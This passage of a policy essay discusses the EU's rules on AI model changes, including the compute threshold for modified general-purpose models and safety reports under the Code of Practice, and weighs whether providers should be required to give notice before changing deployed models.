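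None of the high-risk duties apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for benefits systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

### Changes to general-purpose models

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If another company modifies one, it may become legally responsible as the provider of the modified model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original:

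computing power used for the modification > (computing power used for the original model) / 3

If a company trained the original model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, another company would have to use more than 10²⁵ to modify it before the rule applied. Few could afford that. The rule is clear, but it measures how much computation went into a change, not what the change does. A company could remove most of a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the threshold, and rewriting the system prompt requires no training.

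The threshold doesn't apply when the original provider updates its own model. Under the guidelines, later training by that provider is part of the same model's life, and the provider has to keep its documentation current. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Under the code, signatories keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years and give information to regulators and to businesses that build on the model.

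For the most powerful models, signatories also send a safety report to the EU's AI Office. They must update it when they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. If a deliberate change is the cause, they must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

This duty is strong, but it concerns very large risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. An update that made a model worse at programming, like the word limits in Claude Code, would not normally require a new report. The report also goes to a regulator, so ordinary users may not learn about a dangerous update even when the regulator does.

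### The cost of giving notice

Companies object that strict duties would slow them down. ACT (2026), a trade association, asked the General Services Administration to replace the "material change" wording in its draft clause with a risk-based standard, citing the burden on small businesses. A small company that builds on someone else's model may also have trouble reporting changes that its supplier hasn't disclosed.

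Delay can hurt users too. If Anthropic had been required to give 30 days' notice before repairing the setting that corrupted Claude's text, users would have received bad answers for that much longer. Constant notices would also lead people to miss the important ones, as Ferrario and Hatherley warned.

These are good reasons not to require advance notice of every change, but a duty can depend on how much harm a change could do. Vought's memorandum directs agencies to keep their precautions proportionate to risk, and the draft contract clause provided for notice only of *planned* changes. A provider could fix an urgent fault first and report the date and the repair afterward. Medicaid already avoids sending people too many letters by writing only to those who lose something. In the invented state with 1,000 recipients, that would mean sending 100 letters before the formula changed.

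The harder problem is who decides how serious a change is. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle and announced nothing, so a duty that depended on the company's own prediction would not have required an announcement. Exceptions for urgent changes can also be abused, as when Arkansas declared an emergency to bring back a formula that a judge had just banned.

A rule can reduce this problem by relying on measured results where they exist. A benefits agency can calculate everyone's new hours in advance, so it can tell whether an update is serious and has little excuse for a late notice. An AI provider often can't do this, but it could record every deployment immediately, warn customers before planned changes that might break their products, and notify them again if later tests show that the answers got worse.
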